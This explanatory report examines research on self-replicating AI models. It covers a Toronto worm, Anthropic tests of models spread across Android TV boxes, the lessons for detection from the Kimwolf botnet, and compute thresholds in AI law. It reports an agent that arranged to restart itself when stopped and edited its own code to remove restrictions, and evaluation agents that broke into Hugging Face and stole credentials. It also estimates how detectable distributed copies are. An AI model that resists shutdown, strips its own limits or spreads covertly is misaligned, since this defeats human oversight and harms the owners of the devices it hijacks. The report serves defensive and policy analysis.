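The success rates would be lower on most real networks, because every machine in the test network had at least one planted flaw, none ran software to detect or block attacks, and each could reach all the others. The 62% is therefore a share of vulnerable, undefended machines. If only a tenth of the machines in a similar network were vulnerable, the worm would infect about two machines at the same rate, instead of 20. It would also use much of its limited computing power on machines it could not enter. Guan and colleagues say they measured how well the worm reasons about individual flaws and did not test whether it could find rare targets or survive active monitoring.

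They also deliberately made no effort to hide the worm. It did not encrypt its messages, cover its tracks or conceal its use of the machines' processors, and it left consistent signs that defenders could look for. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the study stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. The researchers kept the code private and left parts of the design out of their paper, including details of the harness and its tools. The university is setting up a process for vetted researchers to request access, but outsiders can't yet repeat the experiment or check how much of the result depends on the harness.

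A version built to hide would leave fewer signs, but its model would still make mistakes. Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, told the New York Times (reprinted in The Star) that AI systems are clumsy and do odd things that can set off defences. The failed attempts in Toronto support this.

The researchers did not design the worm to conceal itself, but it still sometimes behaved unpredictably. In two runs, the agent arranged for a copy to restart if someone stopped it, without being instructed to. It also edited its own code several times to remove restrictions the researchers had put there. The experiment stayed contained because the essential controls ran outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not reach them.

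## The Anthropic experiment: a model run on Android TV boxes

The Toronto worm took over printers and cameras, but it still needed a GPU with 80 GB of memory somewhere to run its model. In October 2026 Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, reported tests of whether a model could run without such hardware. They focused on "internet-of-things" devices, everyday appliances with a processor and an internet connection, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. These devices are weak, but there are millions of them and many are poorly secured.

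The researchers concluded that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on such devices, but none of their tests showed a model doing so. They combined three results to reach this conclusion, and a different model did the main work in each. *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a summary by the security company Red Code, lists the models' roles.

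| Test | Who did the work | Model that ran on the devices | Devices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Nine types of hardware | Worked on eight types |
| Split inference | The researchers | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 15 Android TV boxes | 0.39 tokens a second |
| Spread | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | A much smaller model | Eight emulated Android devices | Reached all eight in four of five trials |

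### Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware

Cheap devices differ in their processors, system software and free memory, so someone writing an ordinary worm has to prepare for each kind in advance. A language model might instead inspect an unfamiliar device and work out how to install a program there. In the installation test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, got Llama 3.1 8B running on eight of nine types of hardware.

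That figure is a count of hardware types, so it is a poor guide to how often a single attempt works. According to Nolan, the researchers also found that small models completed the set-up task 45% of the time in the first generation, and as much as 84% of the time in later generations, when earlier copies had left them notes. At 45% per attempt, a model would need three independent tries to have an 83% chance of at least one success. The notes therefore raised the chance of success about as much as two extra attempts would have, without the failed installations that might alert someone. The 84% is the best result from the later generations, so a typical later copy probably did somewhat worse.

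These notes are only text, so they add almost nothing to a model's footprint. They also let a small model use knowledge that isn't stored in its weights, much as the Toronto harness did with its reference material. The benefit would be smaller if each new device were a different kind, and a copy could pass on mistakes as well as good advice. Someone launching a worm on purpose could supply good notes from the start, and the higher success rate would then be more relevant.

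Red Code reports that advice from a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, brought Qwen no measurable improvement. Qwen may have failed because of device quirks that only a trial would reveal, or it may have been unable to carry out the advice. Either way, cutting a replicator off from closed models might not slow it much at this task.

Neither Llama 3.1 8B nor Qwen3.5-9B would fit comfortably on one of the TV boxes at 4 bits per parameter. The models take up 4 GB and 4.5 GB respectively, while a box has 4 GB in total and needs part of it for Android. On hardware like this, even models this small have to run at fewer than 4 bits per parameter or be split across more than one device.

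### One model on fifteen boxes

The researchers bought 15 off-brand TV boxes for about $55 each, $825 in total, and connected them. They split a version of Google's Gemma 4 across the boxes so that each one held and ran one piece. The model is a mixture of experts with 26 billion parameters, and it uses about 4 billion of them for each token.

If Android and the inference program leave 2 GB free on each box, the model's weights need 26 boxes at 16 bits, 13 at 8 bits and 7 at 4 bits. Fifteen boxes would be about right for an 8-bit version, with a little room to spare. Quantization therefore reduces the number of devices that a replicator would have to capture before it could run.

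The model produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, a thousand tokens, roughly a page and a half of text, would take about 43 minutes. An agent task of 10,000 tokens would take just over seven hours, compared with at least 45 minutes for a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on an ordinary desktop processor. This is too slow to justify buying the hardware, so it makes sense only on devices that somebody else has bought.

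A small independent test suggests where the time goes. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 at 4 bits on a cheap single-board computer with 4 GB of memory. The 768 MB model wrote about 13 tokens a second, so the board was reading roughly 10 GB of weights a second. At that speed, reading 4 billion active parameters at 4 bits would take 0.2 seconds per token. The TV boxes, at 0.39 tokens a second, took 13 times as long. Their memory may be slower than the board's, and they may have used more bits per weight, but calculation and passing results from box to box probably took much of the time. Better software might recover some of it.

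Saxton also found that a model small enough to fit on one such device can do little. The 1-billion-parameter model followed simple rules about its answers and correctly turned "about a third" into 33% brightness. But it also issued a command to switch on a garage light, although it had been instructed to refuse requests for any device outside a list of three. A 4-billion-parameter version needed about 3.6 GB, but the board had only 3 GB free. The smallest model that copied itself at Fudan has 14.8 billion parameters and at 4 bits would need four TV boxes with 2 GB free on each.

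Splitting also makes a copy fragile, because the model stops if any one of its pieces goes missing. If each box is available a fraction a of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 15 are available is

chance = a¹⁵

The chance that all 15 boxes are available at once is 86% if each is available 99% of the time, 46% at 95% and 21% at 90%. Even if each box went offline only once a month, a group of 15 would lose a box every two days on average. A replicator could keep spare boxes holding the same pieces of the model and resume where it stopped, but it would then need more devices for each working copy. Using fewer bits per weight would also help, because the model would fit on fewer boxes. With seven boxes, each available 95% of the time, the chance rises from 46% to 70%.

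### Two million devices

Such a network could still be large. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) consisting mainly of Android TV boxes, reached about two million. If the same number of boxes ran Gemma 4 in groups of 15, the totals would be

copies = 2,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 133,000

tokens per second = 133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000

The press has also reported a figure of 80,000 tokens a second. Groups of ten boxes at the same speed would give 78,000, so that estimate may be based on smaller groups or faster devices. Overlapping several requests could also explain the difference. If the boxes work in turn, 14 of the 15 are idle at any moment, so processing several streams of text at once would raise the group's total output.

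The calculation also leaves out the delay in sending data between homes. The researchers' boxes were all on one network, but most homes have only one or two boxes, so the pieces of a hijacked copy would usually be in different homes. If each of the 15 hand-offs took an extra 50 milliseconds, a token would take 3.3 seconds instead of 2.6, and the whole hijacked network would produce about 40,000 tokens a second.

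At 52,000 tokens a second, the network would generate about 4.5 billion tokens a day. This would be useful for work that divides into many independent pieces, such as trying many targets. It would be much less useful for a single long chain of reasoning, because each copy would take 43 minutes to generate a thousand tokens.

A replicator would also take a long time to reach that size. Zhou and Freeman expect a "doubling time of days". Red Code gives 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma 4 as the time needed to prepare devices, but these are probably the doubling times, since they match the researchers' description. At 0.39 tokens a second, Gemma 4 would write 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in 71 to 150 hours, a plausible amount for a long agent task.

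One copy would become 133,000 after 17 doublings. At Gemma 4's rates, that would take 50 to 106 days, assuming that the copies never run short of targets and no device drops out. Organizations typically take ten days to detect an intruder, according to the figure Palisade cites, and in that time one copy would become three to ten. But the ten-day figure comes from organizations with security staff, and no security staff monitor the televisions in people's homes.

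### Spreading across eight emulated devices

In the third test, the researchers set up eight cloud machines behind a firewall, each running an emulator that imitated an Android device. They planted a worm on one machine, and the agent directing it had to find the others, copy the worm to them and get a working model running on each.

Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2 completed the whole process, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be from about 38% to 96%. Zhou and Freeman write that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" can complete the process, but the small models still failed to combine the steps.

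A model can be fairly good at each step of a task and still fail at the whole. Suppose that taking over a machine has three steps and a model succeeds at each one 84% of the time. Without retries, it will finish one machine 59% of the time and all seven remaining machines less than 3% of the time. If its success rate per step rises to 99%, it will finish all seven 81% of the time, close to GLM-5.2's result. Real agents can retry, which reduces the effect, but a modest improvement in reliability can still turn near-certain failure into frequent success. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, called the post a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. The arithmetic supports him, because a small model that fails almost every trial today may be closer to succeeding than its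 score suggests.

The worm spread to the eight machines along with a much smaller model that GLM-5.2 had installed, but GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. With 744 billion parameters, it was too large for the emulated devices and ran on a separate server. Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights would fill the memory of 93 of the $55 boxes, assuming Android used none. Unlike the copies that Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model made, the infected machines could not carry on the attack alone, because switching off the server would have left them without the model that made the decisions.

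The result therefore shows that a capable model can manage the spread of a program across simple devices that are open to it, but not that a model can run on those devices and spread from them. The TV box experiment doesn't show this either, because the researchers divided the model themselves, and no agent had to capture 15 devices and coordinate them.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

The warning that small models are only months away is a forecast based on how quickly small open-weight models have improved. If they continue at that rate, the researchers expect one with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after". They call the date a rough estimate.

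The forecast concerns when a small model will be as capable as GLM-5.2, which succeeded only in a simplified test. News reports often dropped the forecast's condition and made a broader claim. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) wrote that small models might be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. An Ars Technica report, *Anthropic warns small AI models could self-replicate through IoT devices* (2026), had them doing so by next year "on all kinds of IoT devices", although it added that the experiment had revealed significant challenges.

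Other measures of progress give different dates. A 30-billion-parameter model is about 25 times smaller than GLM-5.2, which was released in 2026. If capability per parameter doubles every 3.3 to 3.5 months, as studies of the densing law found, models of that size would match GLM-5.2 15 to 16 months after its release, in 2027. But Qwen3.6-27B reportedly beats Qwen3.5-397B at coding, which means that a single generation of progress made up for a nearly 15-fold difference in size. Coding tests are closer to a replicator's work than general exams are, though like other public benchmarks they may overstate small models' progress.

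The trend might also slow if the developers of closed models succeed in restricting distillation.

Repeating the eight-device test with newer small models would check the forecast directly. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a result, so with less than four weeks left the forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. Kim's 8.4-GB version of Qwen3.8-27B, which handled long software problems about as well as the original, would need five TV boxes with 2 GB free on each. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model replicated between servers in May. Small models can therefore complete tasks with many steps, at least when they run on a GPU and their target has one too.

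The exact date matters little. Cheap TV boxes stay in use for years, so a delay of three or six months would hardly change what their makers should do about security. The more doubtful part of the forecast is "soon after", because a model that matched GLM-5.2 in this test would still face several obstacles that the test removed:

- It would have to run on the captured devices, where it might need days for work that a server does in minutes.
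- It would have to gather enough devices for one copy before that copy could do anything, and replace any that dropped out.
- It would have to work in compressed form, and quantization makes some models call tools that don't exist more often.
- It would have to get into devices that require a login, or find enough that don't.

None of these looks impossible, but each lowers the chance of success. Improvement on benchmarks is weak evidence of how soon a model could handle all of them together.

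### What the critics dispute

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux and head of the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. In the post that Nolan quotes, Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own testing software had launched the agents, that the instructions explicitly told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still "failed to demonstrate the headline". According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology site The Register raised similar objections.

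Kurtzer is right that the spread test involved no hacking. Each emulated device had an open port, normally used for debugging, that accepted commands from anyone. The researchers acknowledge this and call their result an upper bound on real-world success. Actual success would depend on how many devices are equally open. Kimwolf's size suggests that many TV boxes are badly secured, so assuming an open port is much more realistic for them than for a company's servers. The assumption may still be wrong for other appliances, including the smart ovens the researchers mention in their opening sentence.

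The complaint about explicit instructions is also correct, since the test measured capability and not propensity. But a person who launches a worm on purpose would give it such instructions and could start the first copy with a program like the researchers' testing software, so the test was realistic in this respect for a deliberate launch.

The location of the directing model is a more serious problem. In the title of their post, Zhou and Freeman say that AI models may be able to replicate without access to a data centre. Yet the only open-weight model that completed the process needs data-centre hardware to run, and it used a separate server throughout. Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a model copying itself from one cheap device to another. The researchers don't claim otherwise in the body of the post, where they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," a line that Saxton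 quotes.

The criticism that the experiment was engineered to succeed is less fair. Researchers who want to know which step stops a model usually make the other steps easy, as Pan and colleagues did at Fudan when they gave each model a machine and the credentials for it. Here the small models failed even with that help, which counts against the view that such replicators are possible now. Later researchers can also use the result as a baseline for measuring progress.

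These objections do little to weaken two of the researchers' claims. The first is that a 9-billion-parameter model, once it has access, can install an inference program on most kinds of unfamiliar hardware, which an ordinary worm can do only if its author prepared for that hardware. The second is that a 26-billion-parameter model can run, very slowly, on devices that would have seemed incapable of it. Neither result depends on GLM-5.2 or the separate server, and the second doesn't depend on the open ports either.

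The claim that a replicator would be hard to shut down is plausible but untested. The researchers argue that there would be "no centralized point to shut off", which is true of a model that carries its own weights and runs on the devices it has captured, but everything they tested had a central point that could be shut off. They advise making devices harder to infect, but ABC News also quotes them as saying that people should "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

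That may be too pessimistic, because slow growth also makes a replicator easier to reverse. If copies double every T days when nothing removes them, and half of the existing copies disappear every H days, the number after t days is

copies = starting number × 2^(t/T − t/H)

The number of copies grows only while the doubling time, T, is shorter than H, the time it takes to remove half of them. With a doubling time of three to six days, removing half of the copies every three days would be enough to stop the growth, and removing them faster would shrink the network. The same effort would have almost no effect on a worm that doubled every hour. Splitting the model across boxes also helps the defenders, since losing one box can stop a group of 15. But someone would first have to find the infected boxes, and faster hardware or smaller models would shorten the time available.

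## Detection: what the Kimwolf botnet shows about finding hidden software

Removing a self-copying model from household devices would require finding it first. Nobody has publicly reported such a model, but researchers have found other hidden software on the same kind of hardware. Kimwolf, the botnet of about two million devices, ran on conventional software, not AI. Its operators used the infected devices to knock websites offline with floods of traffic and sold access to the owners' internet connections. Two-thirds of the devices were Android TV boxes, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs.

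### How Kimwolf came to light

*A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, a report by the small security company Synthient, dates the start of heavy Kimwolf activity to early August 2025. The network operator Lumen began blocking servers linked to Kimwolf and its parent botnet, Aisuru, in early October, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet's swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers*. A partner gave the Chinese research group XLab a copy of the program on 24 October, when Kimwolf had been active for about eleven weeks.

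Kimwolf was exposed by its own traffic, because each infected box regularly used Cloudflare's public directory service to look up the address of a command server, which passed on the operators' orders. Cloudflare publishes a ranking of the most requested domain names. QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports that Kimwolf's domain was already second in that ranking when XLab received the sample, and that it overtook Google for first place a week later.

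Antivirus programs and owners were much less help in finding Kimwolf. XLab found that hardly any of the scanners on VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many antivirus programs, recognized it. KrebsOnSecurity reports that most people have no practical way to see what the devices on their home network are sending. Many owners also never had a clean box. Synthient bought several of the affected models and found software for renting out the owner's connection already installed.

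Synthient also ran honeypots, decoy devices that record attempts to break into them. The honeypots recorded a rise in Kimwolf's probing on 12 November and captured the program on 1 December.

Red Code gives two doubling times for Gemma 4, 150 hours and 71 hours. Even at the slower rate, one copy would become about 5,000 in eleven weeks and occupy about 77,000 TV boxes. At the faster rate, the copies would run out of boxes before the eleven weeks were up. Both estimates assume that nobody removes any copies.

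### Counting the infected devices

XLab measured Kimwolf by registering one of the domain names that the program was set to contact. Infected boxes then connected to XLab's server from 1.36 million internet addresses on 3 December, 1.83 million on 4 December and 1.5 million on 5 December. The number peaked when someone else took down several of Kimwolf's own servers and the boxes that had lost contact tried XLab's instead.

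XLab saw 2.7 million different addresses over the three days, but one device can appear under several addresses because internet providers change the addresses of home connections. Synthient observed about 12 million addresses a week for roughly two million devices. XLab's count also missed devices that were switched off or used servers it could not see. XLab estimated the total at more than 1.8 million devices. Akamai, a company that helped with the investigation, estimates 1 to 4 million for Kimwolf and Aisuru together.

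Estimates of Kimwolf's size differ widely, even though it is one of the world's most closely watched botnets and researchers could observe part of its command traffic. A self-copying AI without command servers would be harder to count.

### What disrupted it

Lumen blocked more than 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru servers over four months, but the operators needed only hours to restore service, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. Unknown parties also took down Kimwolf's command domains at least three times, including twice in December. The operators responded by publishing their server's address in a blockchain record, which no company can delete. Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, told KrebsOnSecurity that after one takedown he watched the botnet grow from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days.

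Kimwolf could grow back so quickly because the boxes were still vulnerable and the operators could reach them efficiently through a commercial service that rents out home internet connections. Synthient warned 11 such services on 17 December, and the most heavily abused one fixed the flaw on 28 December. How much this helped is unclear. In March KrebsOnSecurity wrote that publicizing the flaw had curtailed Kimwolf's spread "somewhat", but in May it credited researchers with slowing the spread dramatically.

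On 19 March 2026, US authorities seized domains and servers belonging to Kimwolf and three other botnets, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators. Together, the four botnets had infected over three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man whom US prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf. KrebsOnSecurity reports that investigators linked him to the botnet through internet addresses, online accounts, payments and messages.

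Seizing a server cuts infected boxes off from their operator but doesn't repair them, and other criminals have kept using this kind of hardware. In late October 2026, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million set-top boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes that a manufacturer deliberately built the hidden access into the boxes. In December, Paganini's *GreedyRat Malware Uses Android TV Boxes for Proxy Fraud* (2026) described a program that runs virtual phones on hijacked TV boxes. Running virtual phones probably takes more processing power and memory than relaying traffic, so it is a closer parallel to running part of a language model.

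### Which methods need a command server

A Kimwolf box that loses contact with its operators sits idle until they reach it again, while a replica with its own model can keep working. The table shows how this difference affects each method that defenders used.

| Method | Needs a command server | Use against copies that carry their own model |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a heavily requested domain | Yes | Only if the copies share an address, such as a model hub |
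| Counting connections to a captured domain | Yes | Only if the copies contact a shared address |
| Blocking or seizing servers | Yes | Doesn't stop copies that are already running |
| Honeypots | No | Works if the copies probe unfamiliar devices |
| Closing the route of infection | No | Works until the model finds another route |
| Tracing the operator | No | Works for a worm that a person launched |

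The methods that gave the quickest and clearest results against Kimwolf would lose most of their value against an autonomous replicator. Tracing the operator would also help less, because even an arrested suspect may have no way to recall the copies. Honeypots would remain useful, because a replicator has to approach new machines to spread.

Defenders have disrupted botnets that have no central server. Sality, which dates from 2003, was a peer-to-peer botnet, meaning that infected computers passed commands to one another. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the security company CrowdStrike and several governments disrupted it on 31 August 2026 with a "peer-to-peer sinkhole". Defenders typically do this by placing their own machines among the botnet's members, so that infected computers exchange messages with those machines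 instead of with each other. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, is now working with internet providers to find and notify the victims.

That sinkhole worked because Sality's computers still depended on commands. If a whole model fits on one machine, isolating a replica from the others would not stop it, so removal would depend mostly on notifying owners and cleaning their devices. Sality had been running for 23 years before this operation, which gives some idea of how long removal can take.

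Some self-copying models would not be fully decentralized. The Toronto worm is designed to depend on the few infected machines that can run its model, so those machines would be natural targets for defenders.

### Signs left by four kinds of copy

The model's footprint affects how strongly a copy shows the warning signs that Air and colleagues list, such as heavy GPU use. Defenders have no real cases to learn from, so the comparison below is an estimate based on the sizes, speeds and prices in earlier tests. It assumes 8 bits per parameter for the model on TV boxes and 4 bits for the others.

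| Sign | 5-trillion-parameter model, at least 32 GPUs | 27-billion, one GPU | 26-billion, 15 TV boxes | 8-billion, one computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk transfer | 2,500 GB | 13.5 GB | 1.7 GB per box | 4 GB |
| Rent, if someone pays it | $1,100 to $1,900 a day | $34 to $60 a day | None | None |
| Sustained load | Dozens of GPUs | Most of one GPU | Much of each box's memory | Memory and processor |
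| Traffic between devices | Heavy, within one data centre | Almost none | Constant, possibly between homes | Almost none |
| Visit to a model hub | None while the weights are secret | Possible | Possible, and unusual for a TV box | Possible |

The frontier model would leave the strongest signs. It would have to copy its weights out of a guarded data centre, which can take months under strict upload limits, and then find 32 suitable GPUs, which few places have to spare. If the copy rented the GPUs, the provider would have payment records like those that helped to identify Kimwolf's alleged operator. If it hijacked them, the owner would lose over a thousand dollars' worth of computing a day.

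Copying a 27-billion-parameter model transfers less data than downloading many video games. On a company's GPU server, the model's memory use would show up in ordinary monitoring. On a home computer, the owner might notice slow games, a noisy fan or a higher electricity bill. A graphics card drawing 400 watts around the clock uses 9.6 kilowatt-hours a day, about a third of what an average American home uses.

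The 8-billion-parameter model would be the hardest of the four to notice, but also the least likely to replicate, since it is smaller than any model that copied itself at Fudan. Failed logins and crashed programs are also signs of hidden software, and a weaker model produces more of them.

### What splitting a model adds

Splitting a model across TV boxes makes each box's share small, but still far larger than ordinary malware. In February 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found a newer version of Kimwolf whose file was only 1.7 megabytes. Each box in the group of 15 would hold about a thousand times as much. That share would take up over 40% of the memory on a 4 GB box for as long as the copy ran, and the owner might see films stutter.

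The boxes would also have to exchange data for every token. At the 0.39 tokens a second that Zhou and Freeman measured, each box would pass its results to the next one every 2.6 seconds, or about 34,000 times a day if the model never paused. Assuming that each message contains 4,000 numbers of 2 bytes, the daily total is

8,000 bytes × 0.39 per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 270 MB per box

That is less than a typical film. Kimwolf's attacks were far more visible. XLab put their peak at close to 30 terabits per second, or about 15 megabits per second for each of two million devices. That is some 600 times the rate of a box running its share of the model. The model is more conspicuous when reading than when writing, because each box has to pass on results for every token of the input. A 10,000-token log would add 80 MB per box.

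Traffic volume alone would therefore be a poor way to find such a group. The pattern of traffic is more distinctive, because a TV box normally receives video from a few large companies and has little reason to contact the same box in another home day and night. Unit 42 similarly advises organizations to detect Kimwolf by looking for blockchain lookups from devices that don't normally make them. A TV box that downloads a language model from a public hub would stand out for the same reason, and the hub might receive many such requests from home connections.

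Constant traffic also helps investigators who have found one box trace the rest of the group, because they can see which other boxes it exchanges results with. A complete model on a single computer leaves no such trail unless it keeps communicating with other copies.

### Many machines, each unlikely to be noticed

A small copy is harder to notice on any one machine, but it may need more machines and stay on them longer. If each machine has a chance q of exposing the copy on a given day, and the machines are independent, then

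chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − q)^(machines × days)

Suppose a professionally managed GPU server has a 10% chance of exposing a copy each day and a TV box has a 0.1% chance. After ten days, the chance of discovery is 65% for the server and 14% for a group of 15 boxes. The group is less likely to be discovered, but the gap is smaller than the hundredfold difference between individual devices. If 1,000 such groups are running, someone will almost certainly find at least one box within a day.

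Slow inference makes this worse for the copy. A 10,000-token task would occupy 15 boxes for about seven hours, or 107 device-hours, while one data-centre GPU might finish it in a few minutes.

The formula is too optimistic for defenders in a case like Kimwolf, with its two million boxes. The owners had almost no chance of noticing, and a suspicious owner would probably have unplugged the box instead of reporting it. Discovery depended on a few organisations that could see many devices at once: Cloudflare through its directory service, Lumen through its network and Synthient through its honeypots. The first discovery also matters less for a small replicator than for a frontier model, because finding one copy does not affect the others, though it gives researchers a sample they can use to work out what to look for elsewhere.

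### Defenders with their own models

Open-weight models can help with that work. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and stole credentials as they moved through its systems over a weekend. The agents were OpenAI's and came from a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion with the help of a language model that separates likely attacks from routine noise in security alerts. The company then used other AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the affected credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours rather than the days this would normally take.

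The company had first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials on its systems. SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, advises others to test an open-weight model before an emergency so they don't have to ask an AI company for an exception during one.

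GLM-5.2 takes up 372 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. A commenter on Hugging Face's post asked whether an organisation with little hardware could use Qwen3.6-27B instead, and another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers, which have 512 GB of memory in total. Quantization therefore already lets a medium-sized company run this kind of analysis. It is unclear whether Qwen3.6-27B is good enough for it, but that model could at least sort alerts on a gaming graphics card.

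Defenders can also tolerate some of the errors that compression causes. An analyst can repeat a failed query on a saved log, whereas a covert copy leaves another trace each time a command fails. False alarms are a bigger problem. If an internet provider checked ten million home devices a day with a model that wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would have 1,000 innocent customers to investigate daily.

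## Compute thresholds and chip controls when models are small

Detection begins only once a copy is running. Lawmakers have tried to act earlier by singling out powerful models for extra scrutiny before their release. Most of these laws identify powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them, which is usually low for small models.

### Why regulators count operations

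In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. It depends on physical chips, which officials can count and sellers can withhold, and very few companies make the most advanced ones.

Large amounts of compute are also expensive. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. At the rental prices in Palisade's study, that would cost roughly $100 million to $170 million, so a threshold at that level spares universities and small companies.

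Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that training compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure, so a single threshold can replace two. The Commission calls this figure an imperfect proxy for capability and leaves open the possibility of changing its approach.

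### The thresholds in three laws

The EU sets the lowest of the three thresholds. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

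California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to the copy of the law in AGORA, a public collection of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), anyone who releases a model above the threshold must publish a basic report about it. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

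New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Both state laws count a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a possible source of catastrophic risk, which could include self-copying. But under their narrower reporting rules, the theft or exfiltration of weights is a reportable incident in itself only if it leads to death or injury. A model that copied itself out without hurting anyone might still trigger a report if it had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

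An earlier version of New York's bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was broader. It listed the "escape of the model weights" as an incident if it gave evidence of increased risk, even if nobody had been hurt. The Senate's replacement amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits that wording.

### A 27-billion-parameter model under the thresholds

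For a dense model, the Commission suggests the approximation

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 27 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for its Qwen3 family. The total is

6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴

That training compute is a little over half the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about a seventeenth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. The developer would have to train the model on 62 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold, or over 600 trillion to reach the American one.

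A dense model trained on 36 trillion tokens stays below the EU's compute threshold for presuming systemic risk if it has fewer than about 46 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that a top gaming card can hold a model of up to 40 billion parameters, so any dense model that fits on one falls below the threshold at this amount of training data.

Mixture-of-experts models can be much larger than dense models and still fall below a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because training uses only part of their weights for each token. DeepSeek trained V3, the base of its R1 model, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token, so this training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. R1's later training added more, but not nearly enough to reach the threshold.

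Quantization hardly changes a model's training compute count. GPTQ needs to run about a million tokens of sample text through the model. For the 27-billion-parameter model, that takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, or a hundred-millionth of the original training compute. Even retraining the quantized model on a billion tokens would add only 0.003% to the original total. Training in 4-bit arithmetic doesn't lower the count either, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

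The example model is still subject to some EU duties. The Commission treats a language model as general-purpose if its training used more than about 10²³ operations. Developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models released under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. Neither the copyright policy nor the data summary would show whether a model can copy itself.

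### Compressed and distilled models under the law

A quantized version of a frontier model is still a frontier model under all three laws, because rounding the weights doesn't change how much computation was used to produce them. A distilled model is harder to classify because it has its own weights.

The EU guidelines treat a company's later work on its own model, including distillation and quantization, as part of that model's lifecycle rather than the creation of a new model. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, this means that smaller variants keep the legal status of the larger models they came from.

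That reading fits a company that compresses its own model, but it does not hold for all distillation. In its annex on counting compute, the Commission says developers need not include the operations used to train a teacher. So when a company trains a student on another company's model, the student's total excludes the teacher's training compute. A company that gives its own student a separate pretraining run could also argue that the student is a new model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

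The computation used to generate training data with a teacher model counts toward the developer's total only if the data isn't publicly available. The developer must then include the computation for answers it discarded. Suppose a tenth of the 36 trillion tokens came privately from a teacher with 37 billion active parameters. At two operations per active parameter per token, generating them would add about 2.7 × 10²³ operations, or 5%. If the developer had kept only one answer in ten, the addition would be ten times larger and the total would reach 8.5 × 10²⁴, still under the threshold.

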